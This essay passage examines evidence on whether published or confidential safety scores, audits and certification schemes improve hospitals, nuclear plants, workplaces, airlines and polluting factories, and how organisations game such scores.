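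Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) concerns publicity without a score. From 2009 the American workplace-safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Employers fined just above the cutoff had probably behaved much like those fined just below it, so Johnson could compare workplaces near each group. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. They seem to have improved to avoid being named themselves, so a study of only the named organisations could miss much of the benefit of publicity.

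Johnson's study is stronger evidence about harm than the restaurant studies, because it includes injuries and its comparison relies on a cutoff rather than on the assumption that two regions would follow the same trend. But a press release about a large fine is much harsher publicity than a B grade in a restaurant window, and it follows a legal finding that the employer broke the rules.

### When publication makes a difference

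In the restaurant studies, publication had clearer effects on customers and scores than on illness.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase intentions on Yelp | 12% lower for low scorers | Higher-scoring restaurants |
| Revenue in Los Angeles | About 5% higher with an A than with a B | Restaurants without a card yet |
| Inspection scores in Los Angeles | 5.3% higher | Mainly the same restaurants earlier |
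| Food-borne hospital admissions in Los Angeles | No detectable change | Rest of Southern California |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked by size. A 5% rise in a score does not mean a 5% lower chance of food poisoning, particularly if some of the extra points came from lenient inspectors. The lack of a detectable effect on admissions is also partly due to illness data being much noisier than sales records.

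Customers responded when they could see the result while choosing, and when bad results were as visible as good ones. In Los Angeles, compulsory display of grades created a revenue gap between restaurants with an A and those with a B, but voluntary display created no significant gap. Restaurants' scores still rose almost as much under voluntary display, perhaps because owners were preparing for the compulsory rule.

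Publishing information is not enough if few people use it. Jin and Leslie cite a 1998 study by Chipty and Witte of agencies that gave parents free information on the price and quality of child care. The quality of care was no better where such an agency existed. Ho and colleagues mention a study in which published ratings of nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but only minimally.

The reward for improving also has to justify the cost. A restaurant can fix a dirty toilet or a warm fridge within days, and from late 1998 Los Angeles let owners pay $161 for a new inspection rather than wait months to replace a bad grade. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that firms with low-cost opportunities to improve responded most. An organisation that would have to rebuild its premises or replace its senior staff may accept a poor score instead.

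Rewarding better scores makes people safer only if lowering the risk is the easiest way to raise a score. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study of published report cards on heart surgery, which concluded that the cards left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. A hospital can improve its published death rate by avoiding very sick patients, who may need the operation most.

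## Does a score have to be public to change practice?

Restaurant owners in Los Angeles had always received their inspection results, and the grade cards only made those results public. Measuring the effect of a private score by itself also requires a comparison with organisations that receive no score. A study of Wisconsin hospitals compared public scores, private scores and no scores. Hospitals with public scores did the most improvement work, but the results two years later were less clear. The American nuclear industry is a counterexample to the idea that scores must be public to change practice, because its operators keep their plants' grades secret and still credit the system with large gains in safety.

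### Three groups of hospitals in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison buy health care, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital's record on deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after allowing for how ill the patients were. The ratings covered surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care. The Alliance listed the best hospitals first and distributed the report with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

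Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals for comparison. A randomly chosen group received a private report on their own performance, and the rest received no report. Seven hospitals lacked usable data, which left 115 across all three groups, though the group sizes in the paper's table (24, 41 and 46) add up to 111. About nine months later, the researchers asked managers which of seven kinds of improvement work their hospital was doing in maternity care, and which of four in heart care.

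| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heart-care activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The last row covers only 34 hospitals, but the difference is large. Managers saw haemorrhage after delivery as a major cause of the poor maternity scores. Those whose hospitals received a private report knew as much about their own results as those whose hospitals were in the public report, but few of them acted.

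Publication seems to have redirected hospitals' efforts more than it increased them. When the researchers asked hospitals where they had focused most of their improvement work in the past year, all three groups gave similar answers, with pain control, the use of restraints and preventing falls at the top.

### Two years later

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked whether the extra work had improved scores. Of the eight hospitals with poor maternity scores in the public report, only one still had a poor score after two years. Among hospitals that had also started with poor maternity scores, two-thirds of the 15 that received a private report still had poor scores, as did almost as high a share of the 12 that received no report.

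These numbers are small. If chance alone had determined which of the 23 hospitals in the public and private groups stayed poor, a gap this large in favour of publication would occur about 2% of the time. One more poor score among the eight would raise that to about 7%.

A second analysis compared how much each hospital's score changed, adjusting for hospital size. Both the public and the private group improved significantly more than the group with no report. The public and private groups did not differ significantly from each other, mainly because the maternity rating of one large regional hospital in the public group got worse. When the researchers excluded that hospital, the public group again improved more than the private group. That result is weak evidence, because a fair test of publication has to include the hospitals it failed to help.

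Only the comparison between a private report and no report used random assignment. The second analysis is therefore reasonable evidence that a private score can improve results, although the count of hospitals that continued to perform poorly shows hardly any benefit.

The 24 hospitals in the public report were all in the Alliance's own area, and its earlier work may have made them more responsive. They may also have had more room to improve. Before the report, 5% of them were better than expected in maternity care, compared with 21% of the private group and 26% of the group with no report. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups this small can easily hide a real difference.

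The hospitals reported their own activity figures, and managers whose poor scores had just appeared in the newspaper had reason to exaggerate how much they were doing. The outcome scores came from patient records, which depend on how staff code each case. In the public group, 62% of respondents mentioned improvement work when asked how their scores would improve, but 15% expected a rise only from changes in coding.

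### Reputation without lost patients

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after, and found no significant shift of patients towards better-rated hospitals. More than 85% of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to switch hospitals would usually have had to change doctors too.

People did remember the results. Before publication, 40% of those surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of people who had come across the report could, and after two years the figure was 46%. Managers at hospitals rated poorly in the public report expected the report to damage their image but not their market share. They seem to have responded to embarrassment, which fits the idea that rivalry between peers can change practice even if no customers leave.

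Other report cards have had less effect. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities where employers had created a report card. Some report cards prompted improvement, but others achieved less because employers and hospitals disagreed over things such as the measurements, financial incentives and whether to publish the results.

### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

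In Wisconsin, a private report went to a hospital's own managers and gave them less information about other hospitals than the public group received. An American nuclear plant's grade is also confidential, but it goes to people the plant's managers can't easily ignore.

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and check that plants met them. The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' shared risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

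INPO describes its current methods in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A team visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, which have typically involved 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. Some team members work at other plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

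The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observes refuelling, start-ups and drills. It compares the plant with written standards in areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and training, and looks for signs of a weak safety culture. It then lists the shortcomings and gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's account gives no formula, so the grade seems to be more an expert judgement than a points total.

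INPO presents the results to the company's chief executive at a closing meeting. The team often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. INPO also honours the best plants at its annual conference for chief executives. INPO testified to the US Senate that 31 plants had earned the "Excellent" grade, the most ever. Rees describes a less comfortable part of the conference, when INPO's president showed the chief executives every station's latest grade. The public never saw these grades, but they were visible to the people whose respect a chief executive was most likely to want.

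Between visits, plants send performance data to INPO every month, and INPO sorts the plants by how much attention they need. A plant in "Monitoring" gets only routine contact. One in "Augmented Monitoring" needs a detailed improvement plan, and one in "Full Monitoring" needs a recovery plan with outside help.

If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the company's board. INPO can also call the company before its own board, which consists mostly of other utilities' chief executives. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It has apparently never done so, since it says that every company with a licence to run or build a commercial plant has been a member continuously.

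INPO cannot close a plant, and its private pressure on Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, was much more effective once a public authority had acted. According to Rees, INPO had criticised Peach Bottom's management for years before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticism on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

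### Did the grades make nuclear plants safer?

The industry's performance has improved a great deal since 1979. By INPO's figures, the median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over time, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. Emergency reactor shutdowns reached record lows for two years running, before rising in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO also reports that far fewer plants now get its lower grades, but it awards those grades itself, so this is not independent evidence.

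Outsiders can't easily check INPO's progress against its own targets either. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of events that could lead to more serious ones. In January 2025 it described this as "proving to be challenging". A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the later targets are harder, but INPO gave no event counts with either.

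Even the undisputed improvements are hard to attribute to the grades, because every American plant belongs to INPO, which leaves no comparison group. INPO also accredits training, circulates lessons from accidents and sends experts to help struggling plants. These services might have made plants safer without any grading.

The NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its grades. It uses five categories, and a reactor in the worst one has to shut down, according to an NRC announcement. Plant managers have therefore faced a secret grade and a public one at the same time, with legal penalties attached to the public one.

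Deregulation is another possible explanation. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Owners who could sell extra power at market prices had a strong reason to avoid breakdowns and shorten shutdowns, whatever grade INPO gave them. Competition could also have led them to skimp on maintenance, so its effect on safety is less predictable than its effect on output.

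Plant closures can raise the industry's figures even if no plant improves. If nine plants run at 90% of their maximum output and a tenth runs at 60%, the average is 87%, and it rises to 90% when the tenth closes. INPO reports the median, which would stay at 90% in this example, but closing many poor performers would eventually raise the median too.

INPO probably contributed, since it found specific faults and could press companies to fix them. But the record can't show how much of the improvement came from grading, or whether published grades would have achieved more.

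### What insurers do with private results

American nuclear operators insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members have instructed INPO to send the insurer their evaluation reports, and the results affect their premiums. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates, numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among INPO's means of holding plants to account. The instruction is a standing one, so a company can't share its good reports with the insurer and withhold the bad ones.

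An airline can decide whether its insurer sees its full IOSA audit report, because the report can't be shared without the airline's approval. Aviation insurers commonly ask about an airline's fleet, pilots, training and past claims. They can use this private information to set the premium, attach conditions or refuse cover. An airline with a good audit report has reason to volunteer it, so an insurer may reasonably be suspicious of an airline that withholds its report.

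Pressure from insurers is weaker when they are competing hard for business, since an airline may find another insurer that asks fewer questions. Insurers rarely disclose how much an audit result changes a premium, so outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive is. No one has published a test of whether IOSA's maturity levels predict claims.

### Candour and outside pressure

INPO's main argument for secrecy is that staff speak frankly only if they trust that others will use the information privately and constructively. This is plausible, since an engineer who expects a newspaper to print her comments may not mention that her colleagues skip a check.

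Secrecy may also make it easier to give bad grades. *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top public category for 2025. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of the stations INPO monitors, some of them abroad, were in its best category. But INPO grades plants against a standard of excellence, while the NRC grades them against legal requirements, so INPO would probably put fewer plants in its top category even if it published the results.

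How much a rater needs staff to be candid depends on where its evidence comes from. The Alliance used records that hospitals already had to submit to the state, so it could publish without their goodwill. It lost some of that goodwill. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in the public group rated the report's validity 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group, and those at the lowest-scoring hospitals in the public group were the most negative. Those hospitals still did the most improvement work. A rater that relies on interviews has more to lose if staff become defensive.

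A confidential score needs an audience that can make managers act. In INPO's case, chief executives compare results, an insurer reads the reports, and the companies would all suffer from one another's accidents. INPO also has a regulator behind it. If it discovers that a company has broken federal rules, it makes sure someone reports this to the NRC. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders explained their approach to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in August 2010. The commission was considering a similar body for the oil industry, but its co-chairman said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

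A private score can also change practice by guiding a regulator. American officials, for example, use percentiles hidden from the public to help decide which freight companies to investigate.

The drawback of secrecy is that the public has to trust the rater. Utility chief executives oversee INPO, and their companies fund it. If its grades became more generous, people outside the industry would have little chance of noticing.

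Publication lets outsiders compare grades with accidents and challenge a lenient rater, but it puts pressure on managers only if many people read the results and can easily tell who did worst. Hibbard and colleagues add that hospitals must also expect another report within a year or two. That expectation may matter even if no further report appears. The Alliance never published a second report, but hospitals were expecting one at the time of the first survey.

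A rater can also combine the two approaches. Hibbard and colleagues suggest giving hospitals their first round of results privately, so that they can correct errors and get used to the measures before publication. A rater that depends on interviews could publish the overall score and the main faults but keep staff names and comments confidential. Staff might still be guarded if they knew their answers could lower a published score, so the rater would also need evidence that doesn't depend on what they choose to tell it.

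## Do voluntary schemes improve the organisations that join them?

The Alliance graded Wisconsin's hospitals whether or not they agreed to it, but many raters score only organisations that apply. An employer that applies for a safety audit may already have hired a safety manager or replaced its worst machines, in which case its injury rate would have fallen without the audit. To measure a scheme's effect, researchers must estimate how its members would have done without joining. Some of the best evidence comes from Canada, where provincial insurers hold injury records for both members and non-members.

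### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

The Certificate of Recognition (COR) began in Alberta in the mid-1990s, and most provinces now have a version. An employer earns it by passing an outside audit of its safety management, and has to pass another every three years. In the two years between, the employer's own staff can do the audits.

To pass the audit, an employer in British Columbia's tourism and hospitality industry needs at least 80% overall and at least 50% in each element, such as training or hazard control, according to go2HR's *Completing the Audit Tool* (2025). Some items allow no partial credit. For example, an employer gets either 20 points or none for making sure workers have up-to-date instructions and training for their own jobs. In the province's construction audit, the scoring tool converts interview answers into percentages, and BCCSA, the industry's safety body, tells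 auditors to read each question aloud exactly as written.

Even with the floor, an employer can offset several low scores with high ones. If an audit had 14 equally weighted elements, an employer could score 50% in five of them, get full marks in the other nine, and pass with 82%. With a sixth score of 50%, the employer would get 79% and fail.

Employers have financial reasons to join. British Columbia offered certified employers a 10% rebate on insurance premiums, plus another 10% for a separate certificate in helping injured workers return to work (McLeod, 2014, *Evaluating OHS prevention programs*). Alberta's rebate can reach 20%, but only if the employer also brings its claim costs below a target. Big construction and oil companies there require contractors to hold the certificate to bid for work. By 2016, certified employers accounted for 47% of Alberta's workforce.

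### Separating the certificate from the firms that seek it

McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, evaluated the Alberta scheme. They matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones of similar size, in the same line of work and with similar industry premium rates. They then compared how injury rates changed in the two groups between 2000 and 2015, a method known as difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

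Effect = (certified firms' rate after ÷ before) ÷ (other firms' rate after ÷ before)

A result of 1 would mean that rates in both groups changed by the same proportion. The result for lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job beyond the first day, was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.88. If the rate at similar firms had fallen by 20%, for example, the rate at certified firms would have fallen by about 31%.

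Without matching, the result was 0.79, an apparent benefit of 21%. Differences in size, industry and premium rate explained about a third of that benefit. Matching could not account for differences in firms' safety practices or their history of inspections and penalties, because the insurer's files did not cover them. If a firm's new director applied for the certificate and repaired the machine guards in the same year, the effect of the repairs would appear as a benefit of the certificate. McLeod and colleagues accept that certification may be partly a marker of such changes rather than their cause.

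Studies using this method do not always find a benefit. The Alberta report describes a similar study of a Pennsylvania programme that certified workplace safety committees, in which injury rates at firms that joined rose relative to similar firms. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues also studied government safety inspections in Alberta and found that claims generally did not fall more at inspected firms than at uninspected ones. One possible reason for the difference is that employers who choose an audit are more willing to act on the findings than employers who are sent an inspector. If so, compulsory certification would achieve less than the results for volunteers suggest.

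### Fewer injuries, or fewer days off work?

Lost-time injuries exclude cases in which the employer gives an injured worker lighter duties instead of time off. Including those cases makes the benefit much smaller. The combined rate, called the disabling injury rate, fell by 3% relative to similar firms over the whole period. The table shows how the results changed over time.

| Change relative to similar firms | Lost-time injuries | Modified duties only | Both combined |
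|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 12% lower | 47% higher | 4% higher |
| 2006–2010 | 12% lower | 28% higher | 2% lower |
| 2011–2015 | 21% lower | 2% lower | 13% lower |

In the first five years, certified firms seem to have kept more injured people at work without reducing the number of injuries. Some injuries may have become milder, but the rebate could also explain the change. Giving injured workers lighter duties costs the insurer less than replacing their lost wages, so an employer in Alberta could earn money back by managing claims better even if just as many people got hurt. Returning to work early can still be good for an injured worker.

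The results for 2011–2015 are more encouraging. Lost-time injuries fell at certified firms and modified-duty injuries did not rise, so the firms were not just reclassifying lost-time injuries as modified-duty ones. They could still have reported a smaller share of their injuries than before, and a rebate tied to claims gives them some reason to do so.

### Who benefited, and whether the score mattered

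In Alberta, lost-time injuries at certified firms fell relative to those at similar uncertified firms by 25% in manufacturing, about 20% in trade and transportation, and 9% in construction. The researchers detected no fall in oil and gas, but they suggest that uncertified firms in that industry may have held other safety certificates, which would make them a poor comparison group. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (2024), a journal article by McLeod and Macpherson based on the same data, concludes that the scheme's success depends on the industry, the period and the type of audit.

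Firms with up to ten employees could assess themselves using a shorter audit, and the certifying body reviewed the result. Almost half of these audits scored 100%, and this version of the certificate had little or no effect on injuries. Self-assessment may be too lenient, or very small firms may lack the time and expertise to run a safety system. The researchers analysed audit type and firm size separately, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

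The researchers also tested whether certified firms with lower scores had more injuries. The table compares these firms' lost-time injury rates with those of firms that scored 100% on the same type of audit, adjusted for industry and size.

| Audit score | Regular audit | Small-firm audit |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | 16% higher | 12% lower |
| 90–94% | 30% higher | 8% lower |
| 85–89% | 28% higher | 3% higher |
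| 80–84% | 43% higher | 12% lower |

Only the 43% figure is statistically significant on its own, but the results follow a fairly consistent pattern for the regular audit and none for the small-firm audit. The regular audit's score therefore has some validity among firms that pass. The earlier study of 1,240 Ontario firms could not establish this for its own audit.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports a similar pattern in British Columbia's construction audit. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference in injury rates between high and low scorers, and accident investigation and hazard control were among the most important. If further data confirm this, the rater could give those elements more weight.

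### British Columbia and Ontario

Across British Columbia and Alberta, certification was associated with a 12% to 14% greater fall in lost-time injuries, and the effect was stronger in later years. But the British Columbia evaluation found an effect in forestry and in oil and gas and none in transportation, while Alberta's found the reverse. The provinces run different audits and classify industries differently, so it is hard to tell whether certification works better for some kinds of work than others.

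The largest estimate comes from the study with the smallest sample, which was done in Ontario. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…*, matched 346 certified firms with 310 others. Lost-time injuries fell by 28% more at the certified firms, and a category of more serious injuries fell by 20% more. Injuries that caused no lost time did not change relative to the other firms. The study found no effect outside construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection effects may have influenced the construction result.

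IHSA, which runs the scheme in Ontario, is less cautious. Its *28% safer workplaces with COR®* calls certification a "guaranteed way" to make a workplace safer. The 28% applies only to injuries that led to time off, and a study of firms that volunteered doesn't show that the next firm to join is certain to become safer.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care in the years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to its codes on pollution and safety. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members did not improve faster.

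At the time, the programme did not require outside auditors and had no effective penalty for members that ignored the codes, so a company could use the programme's reputation without following them. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, but King and Lenox's data end before that change and can't show whether it helped. The Canadian results make it plausible that it did, because the certificate that required an outside audit had an effect and the self-assessed one had almost none. However, a plant can have a certified management system without changing its emissions, so researchers would have to measure emissions as well as count certificates.

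### Why airlines join IOSA

Airlines also have reasons to join IOSA that have little to do with becoming safer, such as avoiding overlapping audits. IATA estimated that the audits IOSA was meant to replace cost airlines more than $3 billion during the 1990s. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study of IATA's safety programmes, traces how IOSA grew.

IATA's new safety audit, IOSA, was slow to spread, and IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004. That autumn, the American regulator agreed to accept IOSA audits when American airlines took on foreign partners. IATA then waived its programme fees and raised more than $3 million from aircraft and engine makers to help airlines in Africa and Latin America meet the standards.

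The case study reports that 23 airlines lost their membership because of IATA's membership rule, which the study dates to 2009 and IATA dates to 2006. The study does not report whether those airlines later improved, or how many of the others changed their operations to pass.

Airlines outside IATA have no such obligation, so their decisions to join are better evidence of the audit's other benefits. Non-members made up 150 of the 388 registered airlines at the time of the case study, and 94 of 449 in 2026. The study attributes their interest mainly to regulators' acceptance of the audit for partnerships. An airline that joins for this reason needs to pass, but it gains nothing more from its partners by exceeding the standard.

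The same study covers IATA's system for sharing incident reports, which grew out of a voluntary scheme at British Airways. Staff there could report mistakes without fear of punishment, and the number of reports rose from 2,500 in 1992 to more than 8,000 in 1999. By 2013, IATA's system was collecting over 160,000 reports a year from 177 airlines. The study treats the growth as a sign of trust, since reports can rise even while incidents fall. But it relies on documents and published interviews and does not test whether participating airlines had fewer accidents.

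### Did safety stars persuade airlines to take the audit?

AirlineRatings says its launch in 2012 led "well-known airlines" to take audits they had previously avoided, because the audits counted for so much in its ratings. It does not name the airlines or say when they took the audits, so nobody can check whether they did so after getting a poor rating or for one of the reasons that had already led hundreds of other airlines to take them.

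The registry figures offer little support for the claim that stars motivate airlines to register. If stars were an important motive, the number of registered airlines outside IATA should probably have risen, because registration was optional for them, but it fell from 150 to 94. This doesn't disprove the claim, since some of them may have joined IATA in the meantime, and a handful of airlines could have responded to the stars without changing the trend. The website's current rules also weaken the incentive for established airlines, because an airline that has gone 30 years without a fatality can get both IOSA stars without the audit.

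### Does a better score pay?

An airline would have more reason to seek a good safety score if good scores brought in customers. Kalemba and Campa-Planas (2019), in *Safety and the economic and financial performance in the airline industry*, tested this with an index from JACDEC, a German organisation that records airline accidents and does not need airlines' consent to score them. The best possible score is zero. The index combines eight elements, including deaths, destroyed aircraft, serious incidents and years without a major accident. IOSA registration also counts, but very little.

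The study covered 45 airlines from 2011 to 2015 and compared each year's finances with the previous year's index, allowing for passenger numbers and how full the flights were. Airlines with better scores had higher revenue, by about 16% of the average airline's revenue for each standard deviation in the index. The index was not significantly linked to return on investment, a measure of profitability.

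The link with revenue does not show that passengers rewarded safety. One of the index's eight elements is an airline's cumulative traffic, measured by how many passengers it has carried and how far. Long flights add to that total and also bring in more money per passenger, so the index and revenue could rise together even if no passenger knew about JACDEC. The sample also came from the index's 60 best airlines, so the study cannot show what happens to an airline with a very bad score.

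### Scoring organisations that refuse

A certificate scheme can leave out organisations that do not apply. An uncertified contractor in Alberta has no published score, although it may lose the chance to bid for work. A rater that wants to compare a whole industry has to decide how to treat missing answers, and that decision can affect the comparison more than the evidence it has.

Suppose a rater takes half of a hospital's score from public records and half from a voluntary survey. One hospital gets 80 out of 100 on the public half and declines the survey. If the rater ignores the missing half, the hospital's score is 80. If the rater fills the gap with the average survey result of participating hospitals, say 70, the score is 75. If the rater counts the missing half as zero, the score is 40.

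If a rater ignores missing survey answers, hospitals that expect to do badly benefit from refusing the survey. Filling in the average score is only slightly harsher, and it still favours any hospital that would have scored below average. Giving a zero puts strong pressure on hospitals to take part, but it treats refusal as proof of poor safety, and a patient who sees only the final grade can't tell a hospital with poor infection control from one that declined to fill in the survey. Raters of AI companies face the same choice when a developer does not answer their survey.

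This problem led to a lawsuit in 2025. The Leapfrog Group invites American hospitals to complete a voluntary survey, but it also grades hospitals that decline, because it can base part of the grade on public data. A group of Florida hospitals that had declined the survey sued Leapfrog, arguing that its method punished them for refusing and misled patients about their safety. A rater could reduce the risk of misleading patients by grading only the evidence it has and stating beside the grade that the hospital declined to supply the rest. That would put less pressure on hospitals to take part than a zero does, unless patients or insurers treated the refusal as a warning.

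## How do organisations raise a score without becoming safer, and what prevents it?

Anyone can see when a hospital refuses Leapfrog's survey. Gaming is harder to spot because the organisation takes part and its score goes up. It might send the rater flattering figures, neglect whatever the checklist leaves out, or turn away cases that would hurt its record. It might also find an assessor who will report it as just within a limit, or put pressure on the rater. The best evidence on how to prevent gaming comes from an experiment with factory auditors in India.

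### Flattering figures from nursing homes

The American government gives nursing homes up to five stars. Inspectors visit each home and set a base score, and the home then supplies its own figures on staffing and quality of care. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that homes' self-reported ratings rose between 2009 and 2013, while the distribution of inspection ratings stayed the same. Homes may have hired more nurses and improved their care, or some may have improved only the figures.

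*Nursing home ratings*, a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the University of Connecticut, tried to separate these explanations using data on individual homes in California (1,219 of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*). If better self-reported figures reflected better care, the homes reporting them should also have done better in inspections, but the researchers found no association in the same year or the next. This is not conclusive, since inspectors may assess different things from those the staffing and quality figures measure.

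Complaints to the state health department offer another check, because the homes don't write them. Inspection ratings predicted complaints, but overall ratings, which homes can inflate, did not. Homes with more to gain financially were also more likely to raise their overall rating through self-reporting, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. From patterns in the data, the researchers estimated that between 6% and 12% of the homes had likely inflated their ratings, though this doesn't prove that any particular home lied. The estimate also suggests that most homes reported honestly, but families can't tell from the overall rating which ones did. Showing the inspection stars separately would help them.

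### Scored items and easier patients

Wisconsin hospitals with a public score did more work on maternity and heart care. Raters want this result if those areas matter and nothing else suffers. The extra work becomes gaming if managers take the effort from unscored work that matters just as much. This is hard to detect because raters collect little data on work they don't score.

The clearest case comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on the results of coronary bypass operations. *Is more information better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that hospitals then offered fewer of these operations to severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

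A hospital can improve its published death rate by turning away very ill patients. For example, a hypothetical hospital operates on 180 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very ill patients, each with a 15% risk. It can expect 3.6 + 3 = 6.6 deaths among 200 patients, or 3.3%. If it turns away half of the very ill patients, it can expect 5.1 deaths among 190, or 2.7%. Its published death rate would fall by almost a fifth, although its surgeons would be no better.

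A rater can adjust for how ill the patients are, as the Alliance did in Wisconsin, but this removes the incentive to turn away very ill patients only if the adjustment is accurate. Suppose these patients have a 15% risk of death, but the rater's formula uses 10%. The hospital would then have 1.18 times the predicted deaths if it treated them all, and 1.11 times if it turned half of them away. Surgeons can often see that a patient is frailer than the records suggest, so they may know which patients' risk the formula underestimates.

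The report cards also improved the matching of patients with hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues found that in the short run they led, on balance, to greater use of medical resources and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. The researchers could detect this harm because they followed older patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not a surgeon operated. A rater could similarly score a hospital on everyone who arrives with the condition, including patients it turns away.

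### Pressure on the rater

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It is a well-documented case of a rater changing its results under pressure, although it did not measure safety. The World Bank discontinued the report in September 2021 after the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions (World Bank, 2021).

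AP's *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021) reports that the investigators concluded staff had altered China's data to improve its ranking, under pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. The changes lifted China seven places, to 78th. The Bank was asking its member countries for more capital at the time, and China's support mattered. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. The investigators also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*.

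Devex adds that Kim's office had also pressed staff to change the report's method to raise China's score. This kind of pressure is harder to expose than altering one country's data, which a colleague can compare with the original answers. A new method applies to every country, and there is usually a respectable argument for it. For example, the invented operators A and B swapped places when the rater gave more weight to hazard reporting, a change many experts would have supported.

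The danger that scores will rise without safety improving is greatest when a rater needs something from the organisations it scores. IATA represents airlines, utility chief executives oversee INPO, and AirlineRatings offers logo rights to the airlines it rates. None of this shows that these raters have changed a result. A rater could reassure outsiders by publishing the data behind each score. Whenever it changes its method, it could also publish the results under both the old and new methods, so that anyone could see which organisations gained from the change.

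### Plants that chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

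Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in their study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably skipped the measurements and made up the results.

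The readings for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, support this. Auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and that 7% exceeded it. Independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

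Restaurant scores in Los Angeles also bunched, even though restaurants did not hire their inspectors, so bunching alone doesn't prove that an auditor invented the figures. It is still a warning sign that a rater can easily look for in its own data before re-inspecting anyone.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the reform, which lasted two years, and left the rest under the usual system. At the reformed plants:

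- The researchers assigned auditors at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These visits are known as back-checks.
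- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

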